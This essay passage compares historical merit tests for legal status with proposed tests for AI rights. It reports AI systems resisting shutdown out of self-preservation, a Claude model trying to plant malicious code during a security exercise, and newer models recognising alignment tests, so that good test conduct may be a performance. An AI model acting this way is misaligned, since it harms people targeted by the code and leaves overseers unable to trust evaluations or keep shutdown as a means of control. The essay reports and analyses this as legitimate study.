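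In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose, mainly for the sake of humans, that advanced AI systems be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The systems they have in mind can do most valuable work at least as well as humans and pursue goals that differ from ours. Under current law, their owners could switch them off or reprogram them at any time, so the systems would have reason to resist, and humans would have reason to strike first.

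Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. As Lopez reports the figures, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000. Trade changes the incentives because every voluntary exchange leaves both sides a little better off, so a long future of exchanges can be worth more than a victory now.

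They think a bare right not to be switched off would work less well, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful. They consider political rights "probably superfluous".

This reverses the order of an earned scheme. A system would get these rights because it was capable and had its own goals, including ones humans disliked, and the pressure to behave would come afterwards. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system with no rights has nothing to lose, so punishment cannot deter it, while one with property can pay a fine. AI Frontiers takes the idea seriously but notes that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour. It suggests trying narrow versions on a small scale.

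Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reject the search for criteria of personhood, which they regard as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns for practical purposes. They think lawmakers can assign some of these without the others. One of their models is maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. An AI system that earned enough to cover its running costs and outlived its owner could be held answerable in the same way without having a vote, an arrangement they call "sanctionability without suffrage".

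Leibo and colleagues think conduct matters because a community's recognition of a newcomer depends partly on whether the newcomer follows its norms. In their view, the community decides rather than discovers whether the newcomer is a person, and no deeper fact could prove it wrong. They differ most from Alexander and Simon on this point. Leibo and colleagues' approach would let a government act without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Its weakness is that a system wrongly left out could not appeal to what it is, only to what would be useful or what the community might come to accept.

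*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights from sentience and offers four possible grounds for AI rights. One is a capacity, such as helping large numbers of people to coordinate. Another treats AI rights as a check on the power of the companies that control AI, so it doesn't depend on the system's merits.

### The case for no rights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark have all recently opposed AI rights. According to Alexander and Simon, all four worry that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Good behaviour would not remove this worry, since a well-behaved system could become dangerous later.

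Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) raises further objections. A company could set up an AI person to take risks on its behalf and let it go bankrupt when things went wrong. Nobody knows whether fines or the threat of being switched off would work on a machine as punishment works on people. AI systems can also multiply overnight, so giving them votes would make "one person, one vote" meaningless.

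The last objection is strong against political rights but weaker against the narrower schemes. Neither Lopez nor Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the vote, and Lopez would assess each copy separately. The point about companies applies to any scheme that moves liability from the owner to the system, including Lopez's, though compulsory insurance might reduce the problem.

Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. But that same month, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, while acknowledging that letting AI systems exercise independent judgement involved real risks.

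### What these writers say about earlier exclusions

Brakel notes that the US Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision of 1857 denied citizenship to people of African descent, and that married women in the Netherlands could not own property until 1956. He regards the end of such exclusions as moral progress but rejects the comparison with AI. The United Foundation for AI Rights, an advocacy group, has likened bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. Brakel replies that this presents "corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy".

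Lopez uses history in the opposite way, claiming in one line that every attempt to permanently subjugate intelligent beings has failed, "from ancient slavery to colonialism". *Ethically Enslaving AI* compares its tiers with the transatlantic slave trade and argues that AI systems above tier 2 would have more protection than enslaved people had. Lopez, Brakel and *Ethically Enslaving AI* do not discuss the examinations that let some people leave a lesser status.

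Salib and Goldstein observe that countries that respect the economic rights of marginalized minorities tend to have less internal conflict, which fits their case for trade. Alexander and Simon say that states' failure to recognize nomadic peoples as persons has led to serious harm and armed conflict.

Alexander and colleagues come closest to discussing merit tests. They describe slavery as a hybrid status, in which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, and they argue that the contradictions helped lead to war. In a note, they add that women, children and Indigenous people once had similarly incoherent positions, which later laws corrected. They conclude that lawmakers should treat an AI system as either an object or a person. By that reasoning, the preprint's fourth tier would be a mistake even as a temporary stage, because the law would treat its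 members as property but protect them almost as if they were people.

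## How far the historical record applies to AI

Most of what historians know about merit tests concerns the people who ran them. Registrars, land agents and colonial committees acted largely under pressure from voters, employers, buyers and superiors, and that pressure had little to do with the candidates. A government that tested AI systems would also rely on human legislators and officials, so it could repeat the old mistakes even if AI systems had nothing in common with João Albasini or Patrice Lumumba.

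Some legal writers have drawn a bolder comparison, between AI systems and the excluded people themselves. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, recounts how the legal scholar Lawrence Solum worried that refusing rights to an AI system might be like slave owners refusing rights to people because they were not white, though he finally rejected the comparison. Samir Chopra and Laurence White thought that such a refusal would be "chauvinistic" at best. These arguments only work if AI systems resemble enslaved people in some morally relevant way, an assumption that a warning about examiners does not need as long as future examiners resemble past ones.

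So with each warning it helps to ask which step in the explanation depended on the candidates being human.

### Examiners and the standards they apply

Officials tended to apply the tests in whatever way was profitable. Findings of competence gave American counties more taxpayers, while every Portuguese certificate deprived somebody of a labourer. With AI, a single company could have financial reasons to want either result. A firm that owns a very capable system gets its work without paying wages, and would lose a valuable asset if the system passed. But the law professor Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that a manufacturer could benefit if a self-driving car became a legal person, because the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for its own accidents. Victims would get nothing if the car had no assets. The firm might then want its most capable systems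 to fail and its most accident-prone ones to pass.

Using public examiners instead of companies, as a defender of testing might suggest, would not guarantee fair tests. Louisiana's registrars were public officials and still applied their tests unfairly, and a government that used AI systems in its own offices or armed forces would have a stake in the result. Unlike any Mozambican clerk, an AI candidate might have a rich sponsor who could pay lawyers and expose an unfair refusal, but this would help only if the system's owner wanted it to pass rather than to keep it.

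The warning about vague criteria has less force for AI, because researchers can test a machine in ways that nobody could test a person. They can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail to see whether its conduct changes. They can also examine its internal workings for signs of what influenced a choice. Researchers could then measure Alexander and Simon's "robust inclination" to act morally as a rate, such as how often the system kept a promise when breaking it would have benefited it.

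Numerical scores can hide judgement. Coméliau's manners guide for the Congolese put a number on morality. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a far more careful scale from 1 to 10, which Anthropic uses to grade whether a model treated a situation as a test and let that affect what it did. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or has no connection to the model's actions, while 6 or more means that signs inside the model link its awareness to a concrete choice. cheema still complains that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how often awareness affects behaviour. In a test for legal status, somebody would have to choose the scenarios, define a broken promise and set the pass mark, and running the test many times would not remove those judgements.

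Legislators may also raise the standard when candidates start to meet it, as they did at the Cape. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that people might call a computer intelligent if it could convincingly imitate a person in conversation, a standard that machines have arguably now met. Some writers have since argued that a machine indistinguishable from a human in reasoning and conversation should have a similar legal status. Now that language models converse fluently, Chesterman replies that Turing's test measured success at deceiving people and could not reveal inner awareness.

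It is hard to say whether this is an honest correction or a way to keep out candidates who were about to pass. When the Cape's legislators raised the property qualification in 1892, they had not learned anything new about what voting requires. People have since learned that a system built from huge amounts of human writing can talk about feelings because people do, so its talk is weaker evidence of feelings than it would once have seemed. A new standard is more believable if its supporters can explain it without mentioning how many candidates were about to pass. Legislators could also publish the standard in advance and let systems that had already passed keep their status, as the Cape did for most existing voters.

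Chesterman's standard shows how hard it would be to publish a threshold. He would reconsider AI personhood if a system demonstrated sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. But he also writes that people don't yet understand consciousness even in themselves, so no examiner could say today what would count as demonstrating it. An examiner could therefore keep rejecting systems without ever raising the threshold.

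### Would people pass?

Many adults would do badly on the moral tests that writers have proposed for AI. Lopez wants a system to keep its commitments even when nobody seems likely to enforce them. Applied to humans, this test would exclude people who cheat on their taxes or their partners, or who don't repay a loan the lender has forgotten. One of Alexander and Simon's criteria, making and keeping promises, would exclude every baby.

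American judges have faced a version of this problem with animals. Chesterman describes how campaigners asked courts to recognize two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as persons who could challenge their captivity. The courts accepted that the chimpanzees were intelligent but refused, reasoning that having rights requires having duties to others. Critics pointed out that infants and people in comas have no such duties but are still persons.

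An argument from online debates about AI extends this point. Suppose adults gave the next generation basic rights only if its values were close enough to their own. Most people would find that unacceptable. A society may jail those who violate other people's rights, but it doesn't make everyone prove that their values are close enough before giving them basic rights.

Someone can accept this argument for humans and still think AI is different. AI systems much less clearly have the mental capacities that call for rights. Their values might differ from those of every human generation so far, and they might not care about the rights of people alive now. Societies have thousands of years of practice in handing power to their children, but none with machines. Opponents of early AI rights add that humans could become economically worthless to very powerful systems, so people might lose everything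 if a mistake were made.

Most of these differences concern how dangerous a system is, not whether it is a person. A legislature that still wanted to test values could call the test a safety rule and state what evidence of safety would end it. It could also give the test to a sample of humans before setting the pass mark.

### What a test does to the candidates

Bad conditions under the default status sometimes forced people to apply, including public employees in Mozambique and Sharon Nicholas's grandfather. Whether a government could coerce an AI system in this way depends on whether the system can want or fear anything. Ending a chatbot session may be nothing like a death, and may not be bad for the chatbot at all.

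A harsh default would still make the evidence unreliable. If deletion would stop a system from reaching its goal, the system has a reason to avoid deletion whether or not it feels anything. Lopez's scheme makes this worse because its assessors would look for systems that consistently try to preserve themselves, which have the most reason to pretend, and then offer them protection from deletion. Under a milder default, a system would gain less by pretending, so examiners would learn more from its conduct.

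*How to Integrate Conscious AI into Society* (2025) suggests a milder starting point, with conscious AI protected roughly as the law protects animals, then moving in stages towards full civil rights. Its formula combines opinion surveys, the history of comparable laws in the G7 countries and the perceived risk from AI. By this calculation, animal-style protection would start with about 44 percent approval and reach 90 percent after eleven years. The figures are speculative, but the order is sensible, because no system would have to prove its good character to get the first protections. The preprint assumes that somebody has already established which systems are conscious, which may be the hardest part.

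Passing a merit test can itself cause harm. Tsomah's family lost their land because they owed tax on it once they held full title. Under Lopez's proposal, certified AI systems would have to buy insurance and pay for their own computing, so a system that ran out of customers might lose the hardware it ran on soon after officials declared it free.

An AI system has no farm, relatives or nation to lose, and its developer might be able to train it to like the arrangement. But such training would make the harm harder to detect. Morris Antelope's refusal of his patent was good evidence that the patent was bad for him. If an AI system refused legal status, or asked for it eagerly, examiners might learn only how its developer had trained it.

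### The case against the comparison

Someone could accept all these warnings about bad examiners and still reject the comparison with AI. A Congolese clerk or a Black schoolteacher was the examiner's moral equal before the test began, so every unjust refusal wronged somebody. Nobody knows whether refusing an AI system wrongs anyone. Chesterman calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous", partly because it overlooks the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He uses Neil Richards and William Smart's term "android fallacy" for the mistake of treating anything that behaves socially as a moral agent.

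*Tool or Colleague?* adds that ordinary language helps create the illusion. Saying that a model "learns" or "bullshits" already partly describes it as a person. The wording of a test could have the same effect. For example, asking whether a system keeps its promises assumes that it makes promises.

This objection is right that a long list of wrongly excluded people does not show that the next candidate belongs. Past societies also gave moral standing to spirits, the dead and inanimate objects, and many people now think that was a mistake. Supporters of AI rights can answer that most of the recent extensions of moral standing have been good and that AI looks more like those cases, but that resemblance is the point in dispute.

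Uncertainty also changes how much harm a mistake can do. If a colonial government had given basic standing to everyone who failed its test, other people would have lost almost nothing they were entitled to. With AI, Schwitzgebel's dilemma applies, and wrongly granting or wrongly denying rights could do great damage. Portugal could repeal its native statute in one sentence because everyone under it was plainly a person. A legislature can't settle AI status by abolishing the test, since it would still have to decide which systems, if any, should have rights.

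Chesterman is less convincing in claiming that the law extends recognition in response to "undeniable moral evidence". Everyone who ran a merit test could see that the candidates reasoned and suffered, yet the tests went on for decades. He also calls recognition a political achievement, which fits the record better. If a conscious AI system existed, good evidence might not be enough to get it recognized. Chesterman accepts that refusing to recognize such a system might resemble earlier exclusions, but he also writes that a shared language of rights between humans and machines "must be earned, not presumed".

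Some AI systems may also be dangerous in ways that no colonized person was. A clerk in Léopoldville could not copy himself or outthink the whole administration. Rights could even add to the danger, which is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to make peace through trade. A moderately powerful system could use its property and contract rights to grow until it no longer feared humans or gained anything by trading with them.

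Governments have often exaggerated the danger from people they excluded, so a claim that AI is too dangerous to have rights needs evidence about particular systems. The law can usually limit a person's dangerous powers without affecting their basic standing, but this is harder with AI. Protection from deletion, for example, looks like the most basic right a system could have, but it might remove people's last means of controlling it. Switching a system off while keeping a complete copy would partly address both concerns, though nobody knows whether a long shutdown would harm the system.

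Another difference is that developers make the candidate. Colonial governments could underfund schools, but they couldn't directly change a candidate's character before his examination. A developer can train a system on likely questions, discard the versions that fail and submit the one that passes. Examiners might then learn more about the developer's skill than about the system. cheema quotes Anthropic's guidance that Claude should behave "consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Anthropic has therefore explicitly asked for the trait an examiner would most like to find.

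Parents and schools shape people too, and nobody thinks less of honest adults for having been raised that way. Systems that fail a test of good conduct are a harder case. In the Gaston County decision, the US Supreme Court would not let a county give a literacy test to voters it had failed to teach. Similarly, if a company trained a system carelessly and then kept it as property because it failed a conduct test, the company would be profiting from its own bad work.

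The comparison may also demean the people who went through these tests. Colonial officials treated grown men and women as less than adults, and comparing a Black voter to a chatbot can seem to repeat that treatment. Chesterman warns that equating AI with oppressed humans may trivialize the achievement of human rights. He counts Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale among the more cautious scholars, who oppose legal personality for AI at present.

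This history can easily be treated as a source of policy options for AI. One of the four models for conscious AI in the preprint *How to Integrate Conscious AI into Society* draws on slavery and segregation. The preprint calls the model ethically contentious but includes it because voters who insist on human supremacy might accept it.

Comparing examiners, such as a Louisiana registrar and a future licensing official, avoids the worst of this problem because it doesn't liken chatbots to schoolteachers. But anyone who brings up Lumumba's hearing only to make a point about software is still using his and his wife's humiliation for a purpose that has nothing to do with them.

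### When a candidate recognizes the test

Colonial tests are notorious for failing people who should have passed, whereas an AI system might pass because it recognized the test. The best recent evidence comes from a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. A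 later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, never did. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting a test. They also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm a real person, so an interview about its principles would have been a poor guide to its conduct.

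Newer models seem better at recognizing tests. cheema reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on Anthropic's scale in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A test can still be valid if the system recognizes it but behaves as it otherwise would. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in which direction or by how much.

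People also passed colonial and discriminatory tests by performing, so those tests differ less from tests of AI than they seem to. Applicants in Mozambique borrowed European furniture before an inspection, and white Louisianans copied sample answers. Belgian officials visited candidates' homes without warning, and AI examiners would have similar reasons to disguise their tests and watch systems at work. This wrongs nobody if the systems are tools, but any system that is a person would be living under permanent inspection.

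Examiners could also become too suspicious. If they treat good behaviour as a sign that the system has spotted the test, no behaviour can earn a pass. American officials came close to this when one took a request for full title as evidence of incompetence and another took a refusal as evidence of competence. AI examiners could reduce the risk by deciding beforehand what would count as sincere good conduct, and by comparing the same system's choices with and without clues that it is being tested. Stricter checks for pretenders will still fail some honest candidates. How many such mistakes a government should accept depends on what the status would let a pretender do.

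### Telling a strict test from a rigged one

Consider an invented example in which 1,000 AI systems apply for legal status and 50 pass. Officials say few systems were ready, while critics say the examiners were biased. The pass rate is consistent with both explanations, but two checks would help to tell them apart.

In the first check, independent markers grade the same answers again without knowing who gave them or what the examiners decided. In the second, 1,000 adult humans, who hold the status without being tested, sit the same test. The original examiners mark the human answers knowing they came from humans, and the independent markers grade them blind, mixed in with the rest. A lottery assigns the questions, so nobody can save the hard ones for one group.

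| Passes per 1,000 (invented figures) | Strict but honest test | Honest marking, excessive standard | Rigged marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, original examiners | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI systems, blind markers | 55 | 52 | 400 |
| Humans, original examiners | 820 | 60 | 900 |
| Humans, blind markers | 810 | 58 | 450 |

If the test is strict but honest, the blind markers largely agree with the examiners, and most humans can do what the test demands. If the marking is rigged, the examiners' bias has denied the AI systems 350 passes and given the humans 450 extra ones. The two groups do almost equally well when the markers don't know who wrote each answer.

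The problem in the middle column would be easy to miss because the examiners have marked everyone fairly. But about 94 percent of humans, who are exempt from the test, would fail it. Regrading alone would find no fault with the test. Only testing the exempt humans would show that it requires far more of AI systems than most humans can manage.

The markers could regrade a sample instead of every test. If they confirm 45 of the 50 original passes in both the honest and the rigged case, then to reach the totals in the table they must overturn 10 of the 950 failures in the honest case (about 1 percent) and 355 in the rigged one (about 37 percent). In a random sample of 100 failures, they would expect to overturn about one in the honest case and 37 in the rigged one. Chance would rarely move the second number by more than ten either way, so a sample of 100 would be enough to tell the two cases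 apart.

That calculation assumes the candidates are independent. If they were ten models with 100 copies each, the copies would tend to give similar answers, and the audit would be closer to a study of ten candidates than of 1,000. Blind marking could also be difficult, because a machine's style might identify it. One remedy would be to show the markers only what each candidate chose to do, such as keeping or breaking a promise, and not how it explained the choice.

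Neither check would catch a system that behaved well because it recognized the test, since the blind markers would grade the same behavior. Examiners would have to follow the 50 systems that passed into ordinary work. If 45 still kept their commitments when they saw no sign of a test, the results would look reliable, but if only 15 did, most had probably behaved well because they recognized the test. People also behave better when observed, so the examiners would need to measure how much human behavior worsens without observation before counting a similar drop against the systems.

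Even a test that avoided these problems could measure the wrong thing. If the questions assumed a body, a childhood or one continuous memory, most humans might pass and most AI systems fail for reasons unrelated to whether they keep promises. Outsiders could check for such questions only if the examiners published the questions and kept the answers. Mississippi let its registrars destroy applicants' answers.
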